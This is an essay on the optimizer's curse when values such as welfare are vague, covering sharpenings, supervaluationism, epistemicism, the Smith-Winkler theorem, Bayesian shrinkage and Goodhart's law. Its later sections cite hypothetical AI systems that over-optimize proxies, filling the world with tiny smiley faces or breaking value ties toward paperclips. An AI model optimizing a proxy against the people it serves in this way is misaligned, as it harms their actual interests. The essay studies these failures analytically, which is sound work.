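# The optimizer's curse when human values are vague

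## Vague values, their sharpenings and the optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse is a result in decision analysis. Someone who estimates what each option is worth and always picks the one with the highest estimate will, on average, get less than that estimate, even if no individual estimate is biased upward. The result assumes that each option has one true worth and that the estimates differ from it by some error.

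Much of what people want to promote does not obviously have a single exact worth. Welfare and fairness, for example, are vague. Each can be made exact in several acceptable ways, and no further fact singles out one of them as right. Optimizing requires an exact quantity to maximize, so anyone who optimizes a vague value has to choose one exact version of it. The option that scores best on that version may score quite differently on others that are just as acceptable.

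### Borderline cases and sharpenings

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more precisely would not settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes such cases from questions that are only hard to answer with the means at hand. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index, then consult a chart of weight for height. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible inquiry could settle whether he is obese, because the difficulty then lies in the concept of obesity and not in a lack of information about him.

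Values have borderline cases too. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, describes a donor who can give a bag of goods either to a charity for the homeless or to a charity for the arts. The donor may know exactly how much suffering the first gift would relieve and how much art the second would foster. But no fact settles how much extra artistic activity among poor children would make up for one more night of someone sleeping rough.

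Some invented numbers show how this works. Say the goods would pay for either 10 nights of shelter or 30 hours of art classes. Measure value in nights, and let $s$ be the number of nights that one hour of classes is worth. The value of an option $x$ is then

$$V_s(x) = \text{nights}(x) + s \cdot \text{hours}(x).$$

Each choice of $s$ gives one exact version of the vague value, which philosophers call a precisification or sharpening. Suppose that everything people mean by "doing good" is consistent with any rate from 0.2 to 0.5. The shelter gift scores 10 at both ends of that range, while the arts gift scores 6 at 0.2 and 15 at 0.5.

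An exact function is an admissible sharpening only if it respects the clear cases. This rules out a rate of zero, which would make the classes worthless, and a rate of a thousand, which would put one hour of drawing above years of shelter. The function must also respect clear connections between cases. If 30 hours of classes outweigh 10 nights, then so do 40 hours, whatever the rate is.

Supervaluationism is the theory of vagueness built on this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a statement is true on this theory if it is true under every admissible sharpening and false if it is false under every one. Otherwise it has no truth value. One option is "determinately" better than another if it is better under every admissible sharpening. A gift of 16 nights is determinately better than 30 hours of classes, because even at the rate most favorable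 to the arts, the classes are worth only 15 nights. Neither 10 nights nor 30 hours of classes is determinately better than the other.

Under each sharpening, some option on the list is at least as good as all the others, so "some option is best" is true. Yet different options may be best under different sharpenings, and then it is not true of any particular option that it is best. Critics of supervaluationism object to this because when a statement of the form "something is so" is true, it is normally true of some particular thing. Supervaluationists answer that vague words do behave this way, and that a word would be precise only if it were true of some particular point that the word's boundary lies there.

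Timothy Williamson, who defends a rival theory, has raised another objection. The limits of 0.2 and 0.5 are far sharper than anything in ordinary usage, because "clearly acceptable rate" is also vague. The objection is fair, and any calculation with a fixed set of sharpenings is idealized in this way. That is tolerable as long as nothing important depends on the exact edge of the set.

Philosophers disagree about whether to call the donor's problem vagueness. Ruth Chang holds that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome thinks that such cases are simply vague, and Williams agrees with him. *Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) keeps the two notions apart but points out that parity would involve vagueness. For example, Michelangelo might be on a par with Mozart in creativity, while the last in a series of Michelangelo's counterparts, each slightly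 less creative than the one before, is clearly less creative than Mozart. No sharp point in the series marks where parity stops.

### Unknown values and disputed values

A donor who does not know how many nights the gift would pay for can ask the charity, but the donor in Williams's case already has every figure. Hoping that a particular answer is right, or gathering evidence for it, seems inappropriate for someone who knows there is no answer to find.

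A small bonus distinguishes vagueness from uncertainty about a hidden true rate. If the donor were uncertain about such a rate and the two gifts had exactly equal expected value, one extra penny for either charity would break the tie. In the donor's actual predicament, the penny does not settle the choice, a point Williams takes from Chang. Sharpenings reproduce this behaviour. If the shelter gift rises from 10 nights to 11, the arts gift still wins at a rate of 0.5 and loses at 0.2.

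Epistemicists reject this view. They hold that vague words have sharp boundaries and that vagueness is our ignorance of where these lie. On their account, the donor does have an exact rate of exchange, perhaps 0.3174, but nobody could ever find it out. Williamson explains that meaning depends on the usage of an entire community in a way too intricate to trace. Slightly different usage would have put the boundary somewhere else, so a correct guess about it would be luck and not knowledge. The theory is attractive because it preserves classical logic and the principle that every statement is either true or false.

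Many people find it hard to believe that messy habits of speech could fix such an exact line. Dougherty notes that in ethics, epistemicism also leads to facts that no amount of reflection could reveal, whereas some philosophers hold that an ethical fact must at least be capable of guiding action. Williams objects that Williamson's account needs meanings that shift with usage, and the meanings of moral words don't seem to shift this way. Two communities that apply "permissible" very differently appear to disagree about what is permissible, not to be talking about different things.

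None of this is a refutation, but it matters here which side is right. If epistemicism is true, one sharpening is the true value, and optimizing a vague value is a special case of optimizing under uncertainty. The optimizer's curse then applies largely unchanged. If supervaluationism is true, there is no true value for the chosen sharpening to differ from.

Disagreement between people is different from vagueness in one person's values. Two donors may each have a precise rate in mind, one at 0.2 and the other at 0.5, whereas a single donor with vague values can find both rates acceptable. The two situations are easy to confuse in data, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows for the human ratings that people use to check automated judges of AI output. A rater who has to answer yes or no to "is this comment toxic?" may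 think both answers reasonable and pick one anyway. If a hundred such raters choose at random, their tally will look about the same as that of fifty people who firmly believe the answer is yes and fifty who firmly believe it is no.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore model three sources of variation in ratings: real differences in how people read the task, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing a single choice. They propose letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. In a test with five commercial language models as judges of toxicity, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows several right answers.

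### Why the highest estimate disappoints

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named and proved the optimizer's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their model, a decision-maker faces $n$ options with true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$. An option's true value is the expected value that an analysis would arrive at with unlimited time, money and computing power. The decision-maker has only estimates $V_1, \dots, V_n$, such as those from a \$50,000 consulting study. Each estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions of the study would equal the true value.

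The decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate. Call it $i^*$, and let $m$ be the option that is truly best. The estimate of the chosen option is at least as high as the estimate of the truly best one, or the decision-maker would not have chosen it:

$$V_{i^*} \ge V_m.$$

Now average over the errors. Because $V_m$ is unbiased, its expectation is $\mu_m$, the highest true value on the list. So the expectation of the winning estimate is at least $\mu_m$. The option behind that estimate cannot be worth more than $\mu_m$, since nothing on the list is. It follows that

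$$E[V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}] \ge 0,$$

and the difference is strictly positive whenever some other option has a chance of getting a higher estimate than the best one. The proof needs no bell curve, and the errors don't have to be independent of one another. Unbiasedness is enough.

In the simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero. Each option's estimated value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 0.85. Since the option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85, even though each individual estimate was unbiased.

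The expected disappointment is proportional to the noise. If the estimates have a standard deviation of $10 million, choosing among three equally good projects leads to an average disappointment of $8.5 million. Disappointment also grows with the number of options, but increasingly slowly. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's figures: 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The figure is about 2 for thirty options, and continuing the same calculation gives roughly 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. Going from a thousand options to a million therefore increases the expected disappointment by only about half, at least while the errors follow a normal distribution.

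The optimizer's curse is weaker when the errors in the estimates are positively correlated. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winning estimate is half a unit too high on average. If both errors come from the same doubtful figure, such as the amount of oil in a field, the estimates are too high or too low together, and the average overestimate is zero. If one estimate is always too high when the other is too low, the winning estimate is always one unit too high.

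Three identical options are also the worst case. Real options differ, and when one is clearly better, luck affects the choice less. To measure this effect, Smith and Winkler spaced the three true values evenly apart and kept the noise at one. Their original figures for this case were wrong because of a simulation error, so the table uses the disappointment figures from their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

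| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

For a gap of 1.0, the 2006 paper gives 0.22, but the correct figure is 0.54. The curse fades as options spread out, but much more slowly than the paper's figure suggests.

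### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates as noisy evidence and combine them with what one believed beforehand. Suppose that true values in this line of business follow a normal distribution with mean $\bar\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and that the estimate of option $i$ has noise $\sigma_i$. Bayes' rule then gives the corrected estimate

$$\hat\mu_i = \alpha_i V_i + (1 - \alpha_i)\,\bar\mu, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_i^2/\tau^2}.$$

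The correction pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls noisier estimates harder. Choosing by the corrected estimates removes the curse entirely, because $\hat\mu_i$ is by definition the expected true value of option $i$ given the data. This holds for every option, so it also holds for whichever one the decision-maker picks after looking at the data.

That guarantee depends on the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a walk-through of the argument, notes that the proof uses the prior twice, once as the decision-maker's belief and once as the process that generated the true values. If the belief is too wide, the correction is too weak and some disappointment remains. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from. The worry is also practical. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues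 (2025) study large-scale online experiments at Meta, which use the same data to select a treatment and to measure its effect. They warn that Bayesian corrections may be especially sensitive to the prior under this kind of selection, and add experiment-specific shrinkage factors to make the method more robust.

### An inflated estimate or a wrong choice

The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in a 2026 post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, that the problem is an over-optimistic forecast of what the choice will bring, which does not prove that the optimizer chose badly. Whether the choice itself is at fault depends on the noise.

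If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing known beforehand favours one option over another, $\alpha_i is the same for every option. The correction then moves every estimate the same fraction of the way towards the same mean, so the ranking doesn't change. The decision-maker should still pick the option with the highest raw estimate, but should expect less from it than that estimate. It will sometimes be the wrong option (27% of the time at a gap of 1.0 in the table), but no other impartial use of the same estimates would do better.

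When the options have unequal noise, the correction can change their ranking. Suppose the prior mean is 50 and $\tau$ is 10. Option A has an estimate of 60 with noise 5, and option B has an estimate of 70 with noise 20. For A, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 58. For B, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the corrected estimate is 54, so A now ranks above B. A longer list makes the problem worse, because with more noisy options it is more likely that a large error puts one of them first.

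A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the curse with boxes of coins. One box has an accurate label of 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels are distorted by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of those labels is 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 15 fewer coins than expected, and 5 fewer than the box marked 50 would have given.

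Those are separate losses, and a cure for one need not cure the other. If a decision-maker has two independent sets of estimates, choosing by the first set and forecasting by the second gives an honest forecast on average. It does nothing to improve the choice, and may make it worse, since the choice now rests on only part of the evidence. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, likewise treats overestimation of the winner and regret over the choice as distinct targets and shows that the best correction depends on which of them the decision-maker cares about. (The vocabulary is treacherous here. Ben-Haim uses "regret" for the disappointment, while many other writers use it for what the decision-maker lost by not choosing the best option.)

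### From one true value to many sharpenings

Suppose someone has programmed a computer to find the donor's best gift at a rate of 0.5, and it selects the art classes over the other gift. The art classes' own score, meaning their value under the sharpening that the computer optimized, is 15. Their rival score, meaning their value under the sharpening at 0.2, is 6. The best available gift scores 10 under the rival sharpening, so the donor loses 4 by that standard, rather than the full drop of 9 between the two scores. This loss is called the shortfall. It is the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one, both measured under the same sharpening.

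The drop can be large even when the shortfall is small, just as an estimate can be inflated even when the choice is good. If a rival sharpening gives every option a low score, the chosen option's score will drop a lot, but that option may still be the best one.

Not much can go wrong when a donor chooses between two gifts. The risk is greater when a computer searches millions of possible gifts, many of them unlike anything a donor has ever considered. Borderline cases are common in unfamiliar territory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, because nobody has yet needed to develop criteria for it. Sharpenings that agree about every ordinary gift might then disagree about which gift is best. This resembles Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimize it, except that the usual statements of the law assume a true value behind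 the measure. Such disagreement also matters for what the donor may choose, since philosophers' rules for choosing under indeterminate values differ over whether being best under one sharpening is enough to make an option permissible.

The option that wins at a rate of 0.5 might also be close to the best at 0.2, or it might be slightly less good there, or nearly worthless. Smith and Winkler's theorem does not settle which, because the score at 0.5 is not an estimate of the score at 0.2. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the option that is best under one sharpening is extreme there and poor under the rest.

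## What the curse says when no sharpening is the true one

Smith and Winkler's proof compares an estimate with a true value. A donor who accepts every rate from 0.2 to 0.5 has no true value to use in that proof, but each rate gives each gift an exact score. Comparing a gift's scores at different rates leads to a weaker result than Smith and Winkler's, but one that requires almost no assumptions.

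### The inequality for two sharpenings

Let $s$ and $t$ be two admissible sharpenings of the same value, both scoring the same list of options. Write $x_s$ for the option that is best under $s$ and $x_t$ for the option that is best under $t$. Nothing on the list scores higher under $s$ than $x_s$ does, and $x_t$ is on the list. The same holds the other way round:

$$V_s(x_s) \ge V_s(x_t), \qquad V_t(x_t) \ge V_t(x_s).$$

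Add the two lines and halve the result:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[V_s(x_s) + V_t(x_t)\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V_t(x_s) + V_s(x_t)\big].$$

Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to optimize $s$ or $t$. The left side is the chosen option's own score averaged over both outcomes, and the right side is its average rival score. So the own score is, on average, at least as high as the rival score. The two averages are equal only if $x_s$ is also among the best options under $t$ and $x_t$ is also among the best under $s$.

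Similarly, if two diners each order their favourite dish, swapping plates can't raise their combined enjoyment, because neither would get a dish they like better.

The proof uses only the fact that each option is best by its own standard. Neither sharpening has to be true or an unbiased estimate of anything, and the two can be closely related or entirely independent.

Rearranging the terms shows how large the gap is:

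$$\text{average own} - \text{average rival} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V_s(x_s) - V_s(x_t)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V_t(x_t) - V_t(x_s)\big].$$

The first bracket is the shortfall of $x_t$ under $s$, and the second is the shortfall of $x_s$ under $t$. For a single choice, the shortfall can differ from the drop from own score to rival score, but the two are equal when averaged over both directions. In the donor example, optimizing at a rate of 0.5 selects the art classes, with an own score of 15 and a rival score of 6. Optimizing at 0.2 selects the shelter gift, which scores 10 at both rates. The average own score is 12.5 and the average rival score is 8, so the average drop is 4.5. The shortfalls are 4 for the art classes at 0.2 and 5 for the shelter gift at 0.5, which also average 4.5.

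With more than two sharpenings, replace the coin by a lottery. Draw one sharpening $s$ to optimize, then independently draw another, $t$, from the same lottery to judge the result. Whatever $t$ turns out to be, no option scores higher under it than $x_t$, and therefore

$$E[V_t(x_s)] \;\le\; E[V_t(x_t)] \;=\; E[V_s(x_s)].$$

The last step holds only because $s$ and $t$ come from the same lottery. If someone always optimizes one sharpening and always judges by another, the rival score can be higher than the own score every time. The donor's formula, nights plus $s$ times hours, gives every gift at least as high a score at $s = 0.5$ as at $s = 0.2$, so a donor who optimizes at 0.2 never sees a lower score at 0.5.

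*Ex. 2.9*, a worked solution to an exercise that originated in a homework assignment by Andrew Ng, gives a similar argument from statistics. It shows that a linear model fitted to one random sample has, on average, at least as much error on a second sample from the same population. If the samples are the same size, a second model fitted to the second sample would have the same average error there as the first model has on the first sample. The first model can't do better on the second sample than the model fitted to it, so its average error there is at least as large as on its own sample. Neither sample is the true one, and the result holds even if the linear model is incorrect.

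### Three plans and the choice of units

Suppose welfare had just two admissible sharpenings. One, $s$, counts mainly how much people enjoy their lives, and the other, $t$, counts mainly what they achieve. A town can afford one of three plans. Plan A scores 10 under $s$ and 2 under $t$, or (10, 2) for short. Plan B scores (7, 7) and plan C scores (2, 10).

A and C are one-sided options, which give nearly everything to what one sharpening counts most and little to the rest. B is a compromise option that scores well under both sharpenings. Optimizing $s$ selects A, which scores 10 under $s$ and 2 under $t$. Optimizing $t$ selects C, with the scores reversed. The gap is 8 in both cases. Neither sharpening selects B, although B scores only 3 points below the best plan under each.

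These figures assume that a point under $s$ is comparable to a point under $t$. The concept of welfare doesn't guarantee this, so we should check what happens when the scale of $t$ changes.

| Scale for $t$ | A | B | C | Average own score | Average rival score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | (10, 2) | (7, 7) | (2, 10) | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 100 added | (10, 102) | (7, 107) | (2, 110) | 60 | 52 | 8 |
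| Multiplied by 10 | (10, 20) | (7, 70) | (2, 100) | 55 | 11 | 44 |

Adding a constant to every score under $t$ raises both averages equally, so the gap doesn't change. Multiplying the scores by a positive number changes the gap but never makes it negative, because each sharpening's best option stays the best under any scale that preserves the order. The sign of the gap therefore depends only on how each sharpening ranks the options, while its size depends on the units. The drop for a single choice means even less without a common scale. For example, in the second row, plan A's own score is 10 and its rival score is 102.

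The donor seems to be better off because a night of shelter can serve as a common unit for both rates, but an hour of art classes would serve just as well. A night is worth 5 hours at a rate of 0.2 and 2 hours at a rate of 0.5. Measured in hours, the shelter gift scores 50 at the first rate and 20 at the second, while the art classes score 30 at both.

| Unit | Optimizing at 0.5 selects the art classes | Optimizing at 0.2 selects the shelter gift |
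|---|---|---|
| Nights of shelter | own 15, rival 6 | own 10, rival 10 |
| Hours of classes | own 30, rival 30 | own 50, rival 20 |

The whole drop comes from optimizing at 0.5 when the unit is nights and at 0.2 when the unit is hours, though the gifts and the rates are the same in both rows. Because a harmless change of unit can move the drop from one sharpening to the other, a drop from own score to rival score is no evidence that someone optimized the wrong sharpening.

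The inequality also does not imply that the rival score is low. If plans scoring (10, 9) and (9, 10) replace A and C respectively, the same proof applies, and the average own score of 10 still exceeds the average rival score, but the rival score is now 9, which is hardly a curse. If a single plan scored (10, 10), there would be no gap. Nor does the inequality depend on plan B. Deleting B leaves every figure in the last three columns of the first table unchanged, yet B is the main reason to doubt that the town should choose A.

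### If one sharpening were true

The original theorem turns out to be a special case with one extra assumption. Let the estimates play the part of $s$ and the true values the part of $t$. The option with the highest estimate is $i^*$ and the truly best option is $m$, so adding the two inequalities gives

$$V_{i^*} + \mu_m \;\ge\; V_m + \mu_{i^*}.$$

So far the estimates and the true values have played symmetric roles. That changes if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the estimate of every option is right on average. Then $V_m$ averages out to $\mu_m$, and these two terms cancel. The winning estimate is therefore on average at least as high as the true value of the option it belongs to, and any excess is due entirely to error in the estimates.

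Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp but unknowable boundaries, so for them this is the right way to read the donor's problem. Suppose the true rate is 0.35, which makes the art classes worth 10.5 nights and the shelter gift 10. The donor's best guess at the rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, so it is right on average. If the guess is 0.2, the donor chooses the shelter gift, whose estimated and true values are both 10. If the guess is 0.5, the donor chooses the art classes, which are estimated at 15 but worth 10.5. On average the donor expects 12.5 nights and gets 10.25, an expected disappointment of 2.25 nights due to the ordinary optimizer's curse.

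The theorem needs no change, but its conditions must still be met. Under epistemicism there is a true rate, but no guarantee that anyone's guesses centre on it. If the whole community guessed too low, the estimates would be biased and nobody could find that out.

The remedy corrects an estimate by averaging over what the true value might be. Williams points out that this is appropriate only for some kinds of uncertainty, so the epistemicist needs to know which kind vagueness is. Suppose an agent can choose between an act with an expected value of 0.8 and an outcome worth 1 if a vague condition holds and 0 if it does not, and the case is borderline. If the uncertainty is factual, like uncertainty about what a button does, an agent who thinks both answers equally likely should value the outcome at 0.5 and choose the other act. If the uncertainty is about which moral standard is correct, Williams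 thinks it should be left out of the calculation. The outcome is then worth either 1 or 0, and the agent can't know which option to choose. Williams is inclined to treat vagueness in moral rules as factual uncertainty if epistemicism is true, but knows of no compelling argument for either view.

### No later result to be disappointed by

Even in ordinary decisions, people rarely learn the true value of the option they chose, as Smith and Winkler say in a passage that Ben-Haim reprints. The decision-maker sees only the outcome, which Smith and Winkler treat as a random draw around the true value. The outcome minus the estimate is the "postdecision surprise". One surprise proves little, but over many decisions the average surprise approaches its expected value, which is negative. A company that drills enough wells will discover that its forecasts for the chosen sites were too high on average.

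They also mention a 1978 objection by the analyst Tani, who argued that calling such values "true" is misleading because they depend on what the decision-maker knows. Tani preferred to speak of "authentic" probabilities. The true value was therefore something of an idealization from the start, but it was still a single number that an unlimited analysis would reach. An unlimited analysis of the donor's choice gives a score for each admissible rate, and the donor already had those scores.

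If the charity delivers exactly 30 hours of art classes, as forecast, the gift is worth 15 nights at one rate and 6 at the other, just as the donor calculated, so the result is not disappointing. The gap between own score and rival score is a disagreement between two standards, which the donor could have computed before choosing. The donor may also be wrong about how many hours the gift will pay for, and that error is subject to the ordinary curse under every sharpening.

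A familiar way to remove the bias is to choose by one set of estimates and forecast by a second, independent set. This works only because both sets are estimates of the same true values. Two sharpenings are not, so a second sharpening can't correct the first in this way. Comparing the two can show that the choice depends on the rate, but not which score to believe.

The Bayesian correction survives as a formula and loses its justification. With a true value to find, the corrected estimate is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how probable each of them is. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that choosing by these averages leads to results at least as good, on average, as choosing by the raw estimates, provided that the prior is right. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, stresses how demanding this condition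 is, because a search through a very wide range of options is liable to magnify any large flaw in the prior. Without a true value, there is no such thing as the right prior. The formula becomes

$$\bar V(x) = \sum_s w_s V_s(x),$$

where the weights $w_s$ add up to one but are not probabilities that a sharpening is true.

In the town's case, let $w$ be the weight on $s$. Plan A then scores $2 + 8w$, plan B scores 7 and plan C scores $10 - 8w$. B comes first if $w$ lies between 0.375 and 0.625. Above that range A wins, and below it C wins. The town could gather evidence about a probability, but no evidence bears on $w$. Equal weights are not neutral, because the ranking they give depends on the units. If the scores under $t$ are ten times as large, equal weights give 15 to A, 38.5 to B and 51 to C, so C comes first instead of B.

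The weights may still express something real, such as how much importance the town wants to give to enjoyment and to achievement. In that case, setting the weights is part of the decision, and whether averaging is a good way to decide is a question about how to choose when values are indeterminate. But the average is no longer a forecast that events could prove right or wrong.

### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

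Goodhart's law has the same difficulty, since its usual statements contrast a measure with what people really want. In Arbital's version, an AI optimizes a measure $U$ that its designers hoped would match people's true values $V$. Even if $U$ is locally unbiased, a search for very high values of $U$ tends to find places where $U$ exceeds $V$.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses a similar pair, a goal and a measure's discrepancy from it. Unlike earlier formal work, it does not assume that the two are independent, but it still assumes a goal. The two-sharpening inequality assumes neither independence nor a goal, but it does not show how strong the effect is.

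In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts about AI that learns human values, Charlie Steiner calls the standard picture "Absolute Goodhart" and rejects the $V$ in it. People are physical systems, and to infer their preferences someone must first decide what counts as part of the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend old preferences to new situations. Different choices lead to different preferences, and the physical facts don't single out one set as the true one. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner adds that several such models can all be acceptable descriptions of the same person, so there is no need to combine them as if one were true and we were only uncertain which.

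Steiner's replacement is "Relative Goodhart", which compares one model of human preferences with other reasonable models. Steiner claims that making the world extremely good according to one model often makes it bad according to others. The two accounts agree on easy problems, such as Steiner's example of a trainer who rewards dolphins for each piece of trash they bring, and so teaches them to tear the trash into smaller pieces. That result is bad according to every reasonable model of the trainer's preferences, so it is harmless to speak of what the trainer truly wanted.

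Arbital's main example is easy in this sense too. An AI that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness might fill the world with molecule-sized smiley faces. Counting smiles is not an admissible sharpening of happiness, because tiny smiley faces are a clear case of something that isn't happy. Relative Goodhart differs from the absolute version only where reasonable models disagree about the result.

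Steiner's models are not quite sharpenings, because they differ from one another in how they interpret a person, and not only in how they make a vague word exact. For Steiner, the choice of model also depends heavily on how people want others to model them, whereas supervaluationism only sorts sharpenings into admissible and inadmissible ones. These differences don't affect the inequality, which holds for any functions that score the same options. But the inequality supports much less than Steiner claims. It shows that the rival score is on average no higher than the own score, which doesn't mean that the rival score is ever bad, let alone often bad.

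### Whether anything can go wrong without a true value

One objection is that if no fact makes 0.2 a better rate than 0.5, a donor who optimizes at 0.5 has made no mistake. On this view, a low score at 0.2 only reflects a different standard.

Supervaluationism does allow for one kind of mistake, which is to choose an option that is determinately worse than another, such as giving 20 hours of classes when the same money would buy 30. But someone who optimizes a single admissible sharpening never makes this mistake, which strengthens the objection. No option on the list beats $x_s$ under $s$, so none beats it under every sharpening. Plan A is therefore not determinately worse than B or C.

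A commenter on the first of Steiner's posts drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter described Goodhart's law as an impossibility result and argued that such results are most convincing when they concede as much as possible to the other side. Under Goodhart's law, pursuing true values through a proxy is dangerous even if those values exist. The commenter thought that the problem gets worse without true values, "or different at the very least".

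A true value gives the optimizer a target and gives others a standard for judging whether it missed. Without a true value, the target is harder to define, but that standard is also gone. The argument that the difficulty grows assumes that a true value only makes the task easier. The commenter's more cautious second thought, that the difficulty becomes different, is therefore easier to defend.

Steiner proposes other standards of failure. An AI can model people in a way they would reject, settle conflicts between models in a way they dislike, or push the world outside what Steiner calls the domain of validity, into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. Steiner denies that some indescribably good world is hidden among the states where the models disagree. For example, an AI might break every apparent tie between human values by picking whichever option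 leads to more paperclips. Each decision might be acceptable alone, but the pattern as a whole seems bad, even if none of the ties has a true answer.

This answer has a drawback, which Steiner accepts. The standard for judging models partly depends on a model, because people's wishes about how others should model them are also preferences, which an AI has to infer using some model. The phrase "a fair way of settling conflicts" is also vague in the supervaluationist sense, but that is no reason to give it up. Vague phrases have clear cases, and the paperclip rule is plausibly a clear case of unfairness. The standard is less helpful for the town, where it may be indeterminate whether choosing plan A is fair to people who care mainly about achievement.

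Those people still have a complaint, because moving from A to B would lose 3 points under $s$ but gain 5 under $t$. The complaint holds as long as $t$ is admissible and the two scales are roughly comparable, even if $t$ is not true. It would be much weaker if the winning plan scored (10, 9), because no plan would beat it by more than one point under $t$.

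## How far the chosen option falls when sharpenings are correlated

The two-sharpening inequality implies that the rival score is on average no higher than the own score, but it does not determine the size of the drop. The size depends on how the two sharpenings' scores are related across the options, so estimating it requires a statistical model. In the simplest model, each sharpening's score is the sum of a part shared by both sharpenings and a part of its own.

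### A shared part and a separate part

Suppose both of the town's sharpenings of welfare count health. Sharpening $s$ adds enjoyment and sharpening $t$ adds achievement. Let $C$ be a plan's score for health, $A_s$ its score for enjoyment and $A_t$ its score for achievement. The three vary independently from plan to plan, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

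$$V_s = \sqrt{r}\,C + \sqrt{1-r}\,A_s, \qquad V_t = \sqrt{r}\,C + \sqrt{1-r}\,A_t.$$

The square roots keep the standard deviation of both totals at 1 and make $r$ the correlation between them. The correlation becomes negative if $C$ counts in a plan's favour under one sharpening and against it under the other.

The remainder $V_t - rV_s$ is uncorrelated with $V_s$, and for normal scores like these that makes it independent of $V_s$. Picking the plan with the highest $V_s$ therefore does nothing to the remainder, which still averages zero. It follows that

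$$E[V_t(x_s)] = r\,E[V_s(x_s)].$$

With a million plans, the expected own score is 4.86 standard deviations above the average plan. The best plan under $t$ has the same expected score under $t$, so the chosen plan's expected shortfall under $t$ is $(1-r)$ times 4.86. The last column of the table gives the scores of a compromise option, the plan with the highest sum of $V_s$ and $V_t$.

| Correlation $r$ | Rival score | Shortfall under the rival | Plans above that rival score | Compromise option's score under each |
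|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 | about 6 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | about 7,500 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.9 | about 500,000 | 3.4 |
| −0.5 | −2.4 | 7.3 | about 992,000 | 2.4 |

At $r = 0.5$ the chosen plan loses half its score on average under the rival sharpening $t$, but that reduced score still beats about 99% of all plans. The plan's actual score under $t$ varies around this average with a standard deviation of about 0.9, and the chance that it is worse than the average plan is only about 0.3%.

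At $r = 0.5$, searching a million plans instead of a thousand raises the chosen plan's expected rival score from 1.6, which beats about 95% of plans, to 2.4. The shortfall also grows from 1.6 to 2.4, because the best score under $t$ rises faster than the chosen plan's score. At $r = -0.5$, the same increase in search lowers the expected rival score from −1.6 to −2.4.

Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with the underlying observation. If two quantities are normal and positively correlated, and someone can see only one of them, then picking the highest visible value will probably also yield a very high value of the hidden one. It is also the best available strategy. That last part does not carry over to sharpenings, because the town can compute both scores. At $r = 0.5$, the compromise option gives up about 0.7 under $s$ and gains about 1.8 under $t$. (These sizes assume that one standard deviation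 under $s$ is comparable to one under $t$. The ranks in the table don't depend on that.)

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this effect "regressional Goodhart". In its model, a measure equals the goal plus normal noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise, and the goal is predictably lower than the measure. The paper calls this the most fundamental form of Goodhart's law because no inexact measure can avoid it. The shared-part model has the same structure, except that neither score is the goal. Enjoyment is the noise in $V_s$ when options are judged by $t$, and achievement is the noise in $V_t$ when they are judged by $s$.

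Manheim and Garrabrant contrast this with "extremal Goodhart", in which selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Assuming a single correlation for the whole list rules that out. Assuming normal scores also matters more than it may seem.

### Heavy tails

At $r = 0.5$, a plan that scores 4.86 under $s$ typically has health and enjoyment both about 3.4 standard deviations above average. A plan with average health and enjoyment at 6.9 would also score 4.86, but a normal distribution thins out so fast that one value of 6.9 is far rarer than two values of 3.4 together. The winner therefore scores high on the component that $s$ and $t$ share.

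Now suppose that enjoyment has a heavy tail. Perhaps $s$ counts the intensity of pleasure without limit, and a few strange plans score hundreds of times higher on enjoyment than any ordinary plan. A very high total then most likely comes from a single enormous enjoyment score, with little contribution from health.

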